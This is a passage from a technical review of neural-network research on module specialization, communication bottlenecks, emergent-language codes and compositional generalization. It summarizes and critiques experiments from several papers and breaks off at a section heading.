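Splitting the inputs helps only if the sub-tasks are separable. Béna and Goodman tested this in 2025 by varying how often the two digits were equal. When they were usually equal, the modules did not specialize, because recognizing one digit was usually enough to identify the other. The same would happen in the colour-shape task if red objects were almost always circles.

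Specialization was stronger when the two modules received letters from separate sets than when they received digits from the same set. What a module learns about one set of letters is less useful for the other set, so there is less reason for both modules to learn both jobs.

Sometimes the separable parts exist but the inputs mix them. Qian and colleagues addressed this problem with a penalty that imitates the activity-dependent noise described earlier:

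$$L_{\mathrm{WA}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big(W_{\ell,ij}\big)^2\,h_{\ell,j}^2$$

Here h_{ℓ,j} is the activity of unit j in layer ℓ, and W_{ℓ,ij} is the weight of its connection to unit i in the next layer. The penalty is larger for a unit that is both very active and strongly connected.

In one task, four functions each took a single input, but two of the inputs first had to be blended. Networks with the penalty developed three groups of connections in the first layer, one of which did the blending, and four separate groups in the later layers. In a second task, the blending had to come after the functions, and the networks kept four separate groups until the last layer. The penalty therefore led the networks to divide in the right places without the designers specifying how or where. It worked much less well with tanh and sigmoid activation functions, whose output levels off, so it may not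 carry over to recurrent modules that use them, such as LSTMs.

The exponential data requirement mentioned earlier arises because the network needs training points close enough together to show that changing an irrelevant input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate the number of points as roughly

$$N^*\sim\beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\right)^{D}$$

where D is the number of inputs, L is the range of each, Δx is the distance over which the function is nearly straight, and β allows for errors in estimating slopes. If L/Δx is 10, four inputs require about 40,000β points and five require about 500,000β. A network whose designers had already separated the inputs could learn each function on its own and would need about as many points as for a single input.

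This requirement weakens the case that a bottleneck alone will produce the right modules. In the experiment with the bell-shaped function, the researchers knew the correct split and built it in. When nobody knows the split, a network may need examples of so many combinations that few new ones remain to generalize to.

### Keeping every module in use

Mittal and colleagues examined modules that had to divide the work without a split of the inputs. They generated data from known rules, so they could check whether each module had learned one. In the simplest task, a network receives two numbers and the index c of a rule, and the correct answer is

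$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

One rule might be 2x₁ − x₂ and another x₁ + 3x₂. Similar tasks for attention and recurrent networks let the rule change from one position or time step to the next. The researchers trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between two and 32 rules. Four designs had roughly equal numbers of parameters:

| Design | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network receives the numbers and the rule |
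| Modular | Every module receives everything and proposes an answer with a confidence, and the network averages the answers by confidence |
| Modular, routed by rule | The same, but the weights in the average depend only on the rule |
| Oracle | The designers assign one module to each rule |

The oracle performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of rules. Ordinary modular networks did better than monolithic ones overall, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic networks did about as well or better. A modular network can represent everything the oracle can, so a lack of suitable solutions does not explain why it did worse.

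Collapse explains part of the shortfall. It increased with the number of rules, as some modules fell out of use and others handled several rules. Networks routed only by the rule collapsed less and specialized slightly better, because the two numbers could not affect the choice of module. But even these networks remained far from the oracle, although they had exactly the information needed to divide the work.

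Forcing the model to use its modules evenly would not be enough to fix this. Mittal and colleagues tested a baseline that activated modules at random, and it had no collapse but almost no specialization, like the second row of the earlier table. They suggest balancing penalties, better routing and changes to the learning rate as remedies, but did not test them. They also used the same generic training settings for every model, so careful tuning might reduce the gap to the oracle.

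The modules in this study did not exchange messages, and each received the full input. The results show that a modular architecture does not produce specialization by itself, but they leave open whether a narrow channel between the modules would help. The study tested generalization to inputs with twice the variance and, for attention and recurrent networks, to sequences of different lengths, but not to new combinations. The attention networks, for example, trained on sequences of ten elements and were tested on sequences of between three and 30. Mittal and colleagues left tests on sequences of rules withheld from training to future work.

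Penalizing what modules share is a more direct way to limit it. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, split a recurrent network into two equal groups of units. A second network estimated the mutual information between the groups. The recurrent network learned to keep this estimate low while remembering two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses.

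With the penalty, the groups mostly divided the two bits between them. A measure of how differently the groups correlated with the two outputs, where 1 is complete separation, averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. All 20 networks of each kind learned the task, and their mean squared errors did not differ significantly (0.146 against 0.166, p = 0.14). Among networks trained with the penalty, the amount of shared information did not correlate with the error. Specialization neither helped nor harmed performance on this task, and the study did not test whether it would have helped with new combinations.

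Half of the 20 networks with the penalty did not develop clearly modular wiring. Tomoda and colleagues still describe these networks as functionally specialized, but in the example they show, one group remembered both bits while the other had lost most of its connections and produced little but noise. Two groups share no information if one of them has none, so this fully satisfied the penalty. A narrow channel between modules allows the same outcome, because a module that does the whole task doesn't need to receive any messages.

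In the networks that developed modular wiring, activity specialized first, within about 300 training steps, and the connections followed more slowly. In a second task, separating two mixed chaotic signals, the wiring changed much only with weight decay. Removing it lowered structural modularity from 0.088 to 0.013 but left the separation of activity about the same. A network can therefore have specialized modules without clearly modular wiring, and the reverse is also possible.

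### Specialization without a narrow channel

Other recent methods produce specialization through the training objective, without needing a channel between predefined modules. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) tested the same special loss in a fully connected network and in structurally separate experts. The loss alone produced specialization, and separation improved the results further. The fully connected network had to use parameters for strong inhibitory connections that cancelled unwanted activity between its parts. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made modules compete through the loss and kept the accuracy of an ordinary network, but it covered only one to three layers.

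Removing connections can also help, but it matters which ones. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly, by computing the colour of each pixel from its position. They repeatedly removed units whose activity closely resembled another unit's in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units responded to clearer parts and symmetries of the picture.

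A network's score is the share of its weights that could be changed, one at a time, while a vision-language model still classified the picture as showing the same object. At the same number of remaining weights, networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while networks pruned by removing similar units always scored above zero. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture, and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks. The shared workspace also did best at an intermediate size, and RIMs did not improve steadily with sparser activation.

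This score is a weak measure of reusable parts, though. A weight that barely affects the picture counts as a success, and no network had to draw a new combination of familiar parts. The structure also disappeared when one network had to learn three pictures at once, which is when reusable parts should help most.

Do and colleagues offer a theory for the narrow optimum. If a picture needs P basic operations, the best depth is ⌈log₂(P + 1)⌉ layers, and the share of good solutions that are compositional in a network of width W and depth L is at most

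$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

They argue that at the ideal size this share approaches 1, so training almost has to find a compositional solution. Their own formula contradicts this. For seven operations with two inputs each, their rules give an ideal size of 14 units wide and three layers deep, and at that size the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The optimum found in the experiments may still be correct, but this argument does not explain it.

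Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, came closer to testing reuse. They trained a network with three hidden layers on five arithmetic tasks at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and the composite a(a + b). The tasks shared two inputs but had separate outputs. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed many to zero. The researchers then silenced each weight in turn to see which tasks it affected, and for each task kept only the quarter of weights in each layer that mattered most.

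With the penalty, these small sub-networks performed their own task almost as well as the full network and did worse on the others. Specialization developed mainly in the deepest hidden layer, where a score for how strongly weights concentrated on single tasks reached 0.88, compared with 0.28 without the penalty. The first layer still served several tasks. A penalty on squared weights produced larger and less specialized sub-networks.

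Qian and colleagues had found that the same kind of penalty made the wiring of a small linear network sparse but not modular. The two results are compatible, because Shi and colleagues measured which tasks each weight served, not whether the connections formed separate groups. Having several tasks with separate outputs may also have given Shi and colleagues' network a way to divide the work that a single task does not provide.

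Shi and colleagues then took the specialized parts out and connected them along different paths to rebuild a composite calculation, without retraining any weights. This is direct evidence that specialized parts can work in a new arrangement. But the researchers chose the connections themselves, and the network had learned that calculation during training.

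## Whether discrete messages are made of reusable parts

A specialized module is reusable only if other modules can interpret its messages in arrangements that never occurred in training. The codebook experiments could not show this, because none held out a pairing of familiar values from training. Researchers in emergent communication routinely run that test on codes that two networks develop to communicate with each other, and they also check whether the symbols have separate meanings.

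### A game with one channel

A typical game has two networks, a *sender* and a *receiver*. The sender gets a description such as "red circle" and produces a short string of symbols. The receiver gets only the string and has to reproduce the description. The symbols have no preassigned meanings, and the networks are trained only on how well the receiver reproduces the description.

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of recurrent networks on many versions of this game. Each input had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each. Messages usually had three to eight symbols, from a vocabulary of 5 to 100. They trained each pair on 90% of the possible combinations and tested it on the other 10%. They analysed only pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training combinations right, so a low test score cannot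 come from a failure to learn the game.

For our purposes, this is a cleaner test than the experiments on modular networks, because the message is the only route from the input to the answer and the test combinations are new pairings of values seen in training.

### Two ways to score a code

*Topographic similarity* measures whether similar inputs have similar messages. For every pair of inputs, we count the attributes that differ and the single-symbol edits needed to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of counts.

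*Positional disentanglement* measures whether each position in the message depends on just one attribute:

$$\mathrm{posdis}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{I(s_j;a^j_1)-I(s_j;a^j_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here n is the number of positions, s_j is the symbol in position j, and H(s_j) is its entropy in bits. I is mutual information, and a¹ and a² are the attributes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with s_j. In the formula, both attributes have the position as a superscript.

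Suppose there are four objects and two codes for them:

| Object | Factored code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red triangle | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
| Blue triangle | bb | ba |

The first letter gives the colour in both codes. In the factored code, the second letter gives the shape. In the mixed code, "a" as the second letter could mean a red circle or a blue triangle, so on its own it doesn't identify the colour or the shape.

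1. In the factored code, each letter has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit about one attribute and none about the other. Both positions contribute 1, so positional disentanglement is 1.
2. In the mixed code, the first position contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so the score is 0.5.
3. Four of the six pairs of objects differ in one attribute, and two pairs differ in both. In the factored code, the messages differ by the same amounts, so topographic similarity is 1.
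4. In the mixed code, objects that differ in both attributes have messages only one letter apart, while objects that differ only in colour have messages two letters apart. Topographic similarity is −0.5.

Some codes have reusable symbols but no fixed order, so "red, circle" and "circle, red" mean the same thing. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore also used *bag-of-symbols disentanglement*, which applies the same formula to how often each symbol occurs in a message. The factored code above scores 0 on this measure, because the messages for a red triangle and a blue circle both contain one "a" and one "b".

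### When new combinations work

The networks developed codes that worked for new combinations only when there were at least 625 possible inputs. Test accuracy rose with the number of inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In a game with two attributes of ten values each, the same size as the earlier example with ten colours and ten shapes, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0%, and smaller networks did no better. With 100 values per attribute, accuracy was above 90%.

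The networks in the smaller game used discrete messages and trained on 90 of the 100 pairs, with each value typically appearing in about nine of them. Discrete messages and repeated exposure to every value were therefore not enough to produce a usable code for the other ten pairs.

A larger game also has more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran a version that kept the number of inputs at 10,000 and drew them from grids of different sizes. Test accuracy was 92.7% on a 100×100 grid, 66.7% on a 140×140 grid and 22.8% on a 200×200 grid. In training, each value of one attribute appeared with about 90 values of the other on the smallest grid, but only about 45 on the largest. The researchers conclude that the variety of combinations matters as well as the number of examples. Part of the drop may also be due to the vocabulary, which had only 100 symbols, too few to give each value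 of an attribute its own symbol on the two larger grids.

Narrowing the channel did not help. In the larger games, the narrowest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were inputs, or about 2.6 bits more than a perfect code needs. Widening the channel beyond that did not reduce accuracy on new combinations, but it did lower topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, so a narrow channel would seem better if judged only by those scores.

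### Structure and success

Chaabouni and colleagues computed the correlation between structure and test accuracy separately for 141 versions of the game. It was significant at the 0.01 level in only four, about as many as chance would produce with three measures of structure. This is weaker evidence against a correlation than it may seem, because most versions had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation must reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level.

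A version with two attributes of 100 values each and three-symbol messages is more informative because many of its runs succeeded. Among its codes with test accuracy above 98%, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

To see how such codes work, the researchers took two codes that were over 99% accurate on new combinations and replaced parts of their messages with symbols from other messages. Each cell gives the receiver's accuracy on the first attribute, then on the second.

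| What the receiver gets | Code with posdis 0.70 | Code with posdis 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% / 3% | 4% / 5% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% / 68% | 4% / 4% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% / 1% | 8% / 5% |
| Only position 1 scrambled | 89% / 69% | 31% / 18% |

In the more structured code, position 3 usually encodes the first attribute and position 2 usually encodes the second. Position 1 resolves cases the other two leave ambiguous. In the less structured code, no symbol means much on its own, yet the receiver still handles new combinations almost perfectly.

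The argument for communication bottlenecks assumes that a receiver can interpret a new message because it has learned what each symbol means. These results show that it can also succeed by learning a rule for the whole string, as it could with the earlier code based on sums modulo 10. Generalization therefore doesn't require symbols with fixed meanings, though such symbols are a good sign of it. Among codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% had test accuracy above 80%. The figure was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity.

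### Are the measures at fault?

The weak correlation may partly reflect the measures. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, describe a later reanalysis in which Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith attribute the missing correlation to variation that lowers topographic similarity even when a code is structured. For example, a code may have several symbols for the same value. If the sender switches at random between two symbols for red and between two others for blue, every symbol still has one fixed meaning. But the position now has 2 bits of entropy and carries only 1 bit about colour, so its contribution to positional disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.5.

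*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adds that the correlation changes during training. More regular codes generalize much better early on, but the correlation disappears once the codes are regular enough to generalize reliably. Chaabouni and colleagues measured only networks that had finished learning, so they may have looked too late to see it.

However, synonyms cannot explain the code with a score of 0.05. If each of its symbols had a fixed meaning, a receiver with one intact position should usually have recovered at least one attribute. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) may offer a better explanation. It describes ways to transform a compositional code so that networks still learn it easily but people do not. A network can extend such a code's rules to new inputs, but measures based on one meaning per symbol will not detect them.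 This would explain the networks' success without implying that a different receiver could reuse their symbols.

### Bits and network size

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, examined how a code depends on channel width and network size. They point out that when messages consist of whole bits, reusable parts can require a slightly wider channel. With five colours and five shapes, a holistic code needs only 5 bits per message, since 2⁵ = 32 is enough for 25 pairs, while a factored code needs 6 bits, 3 for the colour and 3 for the shape.

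In the experiment, the sender described six attributes with ten values each, or a million combinations, in a message of 19 to 25 bits. The researchers kept certain pairs of values out of training and tested the networks on descriptions that contained them. They measured structure by *residual entropy*, which assigns each attribute its own bits and calculates how much uncertainty about the attribute remains once those bits are known. The score is 0 when each attribute's bits fully determine its value.

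Distinguishing a million combinations takes at least 20 bits, but no network solved the task with 20. Giving each of the six attributes its own four bits takes 24, and the researchers found perfectly structured codes at that size. With 22 or 23 bits, networks above about 366,000 parameters did almost perfectly on the held-out combinations, even though their messages were too short for six separate parts. Like the Chaabouni results, this shows that networks can generalize without a fully factored code. It also counts against choosing the tightest channel that still allows low training error, since that channel can be too narrow for separate parts.

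Resnick and colleagues expected very large networks to do worse because they could memorize the training set. One network with 971,400 parameters did memorize it, using an unstructured code and scoring 100% on training data and 0% on new combinations. But it was an exception, and the researchers found no size at which memorization became typical in tests with up to 1.5 million parameters. They left the upper limit as an open question. Some later work cites the hypothesis as a finding. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), for example, credits the study with showing that too much capacity enables memorization, and uses this to justify a narrow channel in its own design.

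### What remains useful after the bottleneck

The inputs in these games are already divided into attributes, but a network that receives images has to find the attributes itself. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) tested such networks on simple drawn shapes and on photographs of a robot arm holding objects. A sender turned each image into a string of symbols, and a receiver reconstructed the image from the string. The paper compared this system with two *disentanglement* models, the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, which encode an image as ten continuous numbers and are trained with a penalty, weighted by β, that should push each number towards representing a separate attribute.

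The networks trained without labels on 10% of the images, and every test image had a combination of attributes that did not appear in that 10%. The researchers then froze each network and used a few hundred labelled images to train a linear model to predict the attributes from the network's internal vectors. If the linear model can predict the attributes in new combinations, the network has separated them in a usable way.

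The discrete system did better than both disentanglement models, and its lead was largest with few labels or few training images. But the advantage was in the vector the receiver computed after decoding the whole message. Linear models did poorly when given the symbols themselves. In the disentanglement models, too, the layers before or after the bottleneck gave better results than the ten numbers in it. The symbols therefore seem unlikely to be the reusable parts, because much of the useful structure appeared only after the receiver had processed them together.

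Increasing the disentanglement penalty raised the models' scores on standard measures of disentanglement but made generalization worse, and models usually generalized best with no penalty. For the discrete system, the correlation between topographic similarity and generalization was below 0.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers who care about generalization to new combinations should test it directly.

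A wider channel generally helped here as well. The messages could carry between 56 and 108 bits, although 20 bits are enough to distinguish all the robot-arm images. Fixing the message length and removing the random sampling of symbols each made results worse. The variant with both changes was the weakest of the discrete variants. It closely resembles the VQ-VAE, from which the codebook method for modules takes its rounding step, so it is also the variant most like that method.

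The discrete system used recurrent networks to write and read its messages, while the disentanglement models used ordinary layers of the same size. Without a version that sends continuous vectors through the same recurrent networks, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from discreteness.

A newer comparison by Elberg and colleagues is less favourable to discrete messages. They trained a small network to predict attributes from either the messages or the numbers in a β-TCVAE's bottleneck, again testing on new combinations. On pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the network identified 72.1% of categorical attributes from the β-TCVAE, 45.3% from their own improved discrete messages and 34.3% from messages like those of Xu and colleagues. On robot-arm images, the β-TCVAE was again better for categorical attributes (58.2% against 54.2%), but its error on numerical attributes was 21.9, compared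 with 14.8 for the discrete messages. The discrete messages scored higher on disentanglement in both datasets, so a better structure score again did not guarantee more usable messages.

### Replacing symbols with continuous numbers

The colliding-balls experiment in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* comes closer to the missing control. Two identical-looking balls collide, with five possible mass ratios and five levels of elasticity. Each of four senders receives part of the video, and the receiver compares two such collisions to determine which has the higher mass ratio and which the higher elasticity. Training leaves out five of the 25 combinations, one from each row and column of the grid.

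The discrete version averaged 87.4% accuracy on the held-out combinations. The continuous version replaced each choice among five symbols with five numbers between −1 and 1, and its accuracy on them was similar. Discreteness therefore did not improve generalization in this task.

Discrete messages were easier to separate into parts that each carry one property. When a message is separable in this way, deleting one part should damage the answer about one property and leave the other intact. On a measure of this selectivity, discrete messages scored 0.807 and continuous ones 0.722. Training was also more stable with discrete messages, but they had far less capacity, so these benefits may not come from discreteness itself.

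A related experiment tested reuse directly. Senders watched a ball slide down a ramp and bounce, and learned to send messages that let a receiver compare two balls' elasticity and compare their friction. The researcher then froze a sender with a well-structured code and trained new receivers to judge whether the first ball's elasticity was higher than the second ball's friction. They reached 93.8% accuracy on held-out combinations, relying mainly on the two symbols they needed. Blanking the symbol for the first ball's elasticity or the second ball's friction lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while blanking either of the irrelevant symbols lowered it by less than 3.

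The parts were not reusable for every purpose. When a new receiver had to name a ball's elasticity level from a single message, it got 23% right, compared with 20% by guessing.

### What pushes a code towards parts

Chaabouni and colleagues found that varied inputs had the strongest effect. When each colour occurs with many shapes, memorizing every pair is harder than learning a rule. The task also has to reward such a rule. In another test from the study of physical properties, a receiver had to pick the matching category of photograph from five. It was only 27.5% accurate on new categories, compared with 20% by chance, because the sender had learned a separate code for each training category.

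Iterated learning, described earlier, relies on new networks learning factored codes more easily than other codes. One form of it periodically resets the agents, and Galke and Raviv call this the most reliable way to obtain compositional codes.

Chaabouni and colleagues tested the underlying assumption by freezing senders whose codes already generalized and training new receivers on them. Positional disentanglement correlated with the new receivers' learning speed at 0.87 and with their accuracy on new combinations at 0.80. For a receiver with a different, non-recurrent architecture, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. Structure therefore matters more when a code has to work for a new partner, as it would if modules were hot-swapped, than when the same two networks keep using it.

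More structure does not necessarily improve generalization. In the ramp experiment, resetting the receivers every 40 passes through the data raised the share of runs with a structured code from 20% to 54%. Among the 80 runs with resets, those with a structured code scored 79.3% on held-out combinations and the others scored 75.9%. Their overall average was about 77.7%, the same as without resets. Resets narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy mainly by lowering training accuracy.

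The gain can also be small. Elberg and colleagues raised topographic similarity on the 3D shapes from 0.244 to 0.257 by having each new sender imitate the previous one's messages. Letting the new sender choose its own messages, as long as the receiver produced the same images from them, raised it to 0.283, and two further changes raised it to 0.292.

**Separate positions.** The ramp experiment compared messages of one symbol with 25 possible values to messages of two symbols with five possible values each. Both kinds can carry up to about 4.6 bits. Runs with the single symbol scored 71.2% on held-out combinations, about six points below the two-symbol average. But 37 of the 80 two-symbol runs mixed the properties across symbols instead of giving each property its own symbol.

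Dividing each video among four senders with two symbols each had a much larger effect. All 80 runs developed a structured code, and accuracy on held-out combinations rose to 98.3%. The study attributes this to the number of senders rather than capacity, because a single sender with four symbols reached only 87.1% accuracy and developed a structured code in 35% of runs. But the single sender's four symbols carry 9.3 bits, half the 18.6 bits carried by the four senders' eight symbols, so this comparison does not rule out that greater capacity also contributed.

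*CtD* ("composition through decomposition") first trains the sender on one concept at a time. The sender sees several objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and describes them with one entry from a codebook. In the next stage, the sender describes new objects with several entries, and the receiver picks out the matching objects. The table gives accuracy on combinations absent from training.

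| Data | Whole descriptions only | Single concepts only | Concepts, then descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

Every column uses a codebook, so rounding to a codebook does not explain the difference. When the first stage showed only one object at a time, the entries lost nearly all their separate meanings. Showing the sender a blue circle beside a blue square encourages it to encode only their shared color.

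The result depends on a good deal of human input. Someone has to group the objects by shared concept, and the researchers set the number of codebook entries to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts per description. The network also combines entries by a built-in rule, choosing those most similar to the image. Training on single concepts did not help with the QR codes, whose patterns do not divide visibly into parts. On the QR codes, networks trained only on whole descriptions reached 98% with an almost entirely unstructured code, again generalizing without reusable symbols.

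This study also shows how much the choice of measure matters. On the lists of attributes, the code with perfect accuracy had a positional disentanglement of 0.05 and a bag-of-symbols score of 0.98. The positional score was low because the messages had no fixed order, even though their structure was almost perfect.

### From two agents to modules in one network

Some of these findings should carry over to modules, because the sender and receiver usually train together on a shared objective, as modules do. One concern is that Sort-of-CLEVR, a task used to test codebooks in transformers, has only 12 pairings of colour and shape, far fewer than the 100 with which Chaabouni's networks failed completely. Its pictures contain several objects and vary in other ways, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a small set of attributes puts little pressure on a network to avoid memorizing pairs.

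Other differences from communication games make messages with reusable parts less likely inside a network. The receiver in a game has only the message, but a module usually has its own state and may have other inputs, so it can bypass the message, as one of the workspace models did.

Modules also keep the same partners throughout training, and the usual procedure never replaces one with an untrained module. A module that broadcasts to many others has to send messages that work for several receivers, which might have a similar effect to replacing partners. Galke and Raviv report that making groups of agents larger did not by itself make their codes more compositional, but it did when the agents differed from one another or took turns as sender and receiver. By analogy, broadcasting to modules with different weights might help more than broadcasting to copies of the same module.

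Training the senders jointly with the network that supplies their inputs can weaken the code. Most of the experiments on physical properties used a frozen, pretrained vision network. When that network was trained along with the two senders, its features became more informative about the properties, but accuracy on held-out combinations fell from 78.0% to 67.8%, and the share of structured codes fell from 60% to 40%. Modular networks normally train all their parts together, so their senders' inputs can also adapt to the training combinations.

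## How far new combinations can be handled without a message bottleneck

In the communication games, networks handled new pairs once the game was large and varied enough, and narrowing the channel did not help. The choice of training examples may therefore matter more than the channel. If so, an ordinary network trained on enough varied data should also generalize to new combinations.

### New sequences that compute a familiar function

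A network may not need to learn anything new to handle a combination that was absent from training. For example, adding 3 and then 4 gives the same result as adding 4 and then 3, so a network that has learned one order has already learned the function it needs for the other. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) calls this *composition equivalence*, meaning that two different sequences of operations give the same output for every input in a given set.

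They trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six operations to six-letter strings. One operation, "filter", keeps only the vowels, and another, "mode", returns the most frequent letter. The order of these two matters for some strings but not for others:

| Input | Filter, then mode | Mode, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa, then a | a, then a |
| pepper | ee, then e | p, then nothing |

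The two orders agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network trained on one order can get many strings right in the other order without having learned either operation separately.

*Direct models* in this study learned only from the final output. With 80% of the sequences in training, they scored 70–100% on the remaining sequences in some settings and almost zero in others. They did best when the sequences included steps that change nothing, because "sort, do nothing" and "do nothing, sort" are the same function. They scored exactly 0%, even on sequences of two operations, when every operation was a random one-to-one replacement of letters and no two sequences computed the same function.

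Pruthi and colleagues then controlled how many test sequences were equivalent to a training sequence, counting two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of strings. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training set and 70% when all of them did. When they raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy was 84% on the split that supposedly had no equivalents, because many partial equivalences went undetected. A benchmark can therefore greatly overstate generalization even if it never repeats a training sequence.

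The second factor is *module coverage*, where "module" means an operation in the task, not a part of the network. It measures whether each operation appears in the same positions, and next to the same other operations, in training as in testing. For sequences of k operations, the mismatch in positions is

$$D_{\mathrm{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P_{\mathrm{test}}(T_j=i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathrm{test}}(T_j=i)}{P_{\mathrm{train}}(T_j=i)}$$

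where T_j is the operation in position j. Suppose sort and filter are the only operations. If 90% of training sequences but only half of test sequences start with sort, the first position contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 before averaging. Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew.

Models that learned to write out the string after every operation were also sensitive to coverage, but they were nearly perfect on new sequences of random replacements, where direct models scored zero. This gives some support to discrete messages, because each intermediate result reaches the next step as letters with fixed meanings. However, training also supplied the correct intermediate strings, and this extra supervision could explain the whole difference.

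### Which combinations training has to include

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when a network can recover hidden modules from examples. In their setting, a "teacher" network has M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ_m. A task adds a few of them together in its own proportions z_m:

$$W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\Theta_m$$

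A "student" network of the same form sees the teacher's inputs and outputs but not the proportions. The modules exchange no messages, so this setting has no communication bottleneck. A student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination under three main conditions:

- **Compositional support:** every module occurs in at least one training task.
- **Connected support:** shared modules link all the training tasks, so that no group of modules occurs only in isolation from the rest.
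- **Matching size:** the student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. With more modules than training tasks, for example, it could give every task a module of its own.

The second condition matters because a student can fail on a new combination even when every module occurs in training. Suppose there are six modules and training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. The student may fail on the pair 1–6 because it can store modules 1 to 3 with the hidden units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Summing modules 1 and 6 then combines units that do not belong together. Including the pair 3–4 in training forces a common order, and three randomly chosen tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in all, are then enough for the proof. Here the training combinations give the modules a common code, the role that advocates of bottlenecks expect a shared channel to play.

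The same condition applies to ten colours and ten shapes. If each colour occurs only with its own shape, training contains ten unconnected pairs. Now suppose the network represents a pair as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

$$r(\text{red circle})=r(\text{red triangle})+r(\text{blue circle})-r(\text{blue triangle})$$

and 19 pairs that link all 20 values determine the representations of all 100. Uselis and colleagues proved that this additive structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. In their experiments, greater variety of combinations pushed vision models towards it, while more data alone did not. The pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP scored above chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have only part of this structure.

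Schug and colleagues also trained networks on limited data. When training met the first two conditions, modular networks did well on withheld combinations, but two standard designs without modules did not. The modular networks did worse when a test task combined more modules than any training task, and when they were much larger than the teacher. The theory doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the modular solution.

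### Can scale replace modules?

Networks without modules can generalize to new combinations when trained on more data. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained a plain feedforward network on similar tasks, giving it the input and a description of the task. Performance on withheld combinations improved with more training tasks and a larger network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

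A larger network also has more room to memorize, so this result needs an explanation. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a plain network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 doubles the part of the neuron count that depends on the number of modules, while the number of ways to choose six modules rises from 8,008 to 906,192. As modules are added, memorization therefore comes to require far more capacity than the general solution. The proof shows that this solution exists, but not that training will find it.

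The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schug and colleagues gave the networks few examples of each task, while Redhardt and colleagues kept drawing new examples and used many more tasks. With little data, a built-in modular structure can supply what a plain network would have to learn.

Scale did not remove the need for good coverage. Plain networks also did worse when some modules were missing from training, formed isolated groups or were rare. Having a few very common modules did no harm, so the problem was too little exposure to some modules rather than imbalance itself.

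The networks that generalized had also separated the parts of the task internally. In one test, the description consisted only of example inputs and outputs. A linear model could not recover the task's modules from it (R² = −0.23, where 1 is perfect) but could recover them from the network's hidden layer (R² = 0.90). The network reached an R² of 0.97 on withheld combinations. It had no codebook and no limit on its internal messages, so neither is necessary for this kind of separation.

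These tasks were synthetic, which allowed complete control over coverage. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coverage with a simulated robot that had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. With the total number of demonstrations held fixed, a robot trained on four of the 64 tasks succeeded less than 1% of the time on the others, even though every object, container and button occurred in training.

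Training on 16 tasks that included every pair of values exactly once gave 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, compared with 78.6% overall when training on all 64. We can build such a set by numbering the values from 0 to 3 and choosing the button whose number is the sum of the object's and container's numbers, modulo 4. This is a relatively easy test, however, because every new task shares two of its three values with some training task. Tasks that depend on interactions among more than two parts may need wider coverage.

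Robots trained on too few tasks often had the skill a new instruction required but used a different one. Fine-tuning with one demonstration per task raised success from 0.4% to 54.7%, but the instructions were then no longer new.

### Dividing the image encoder

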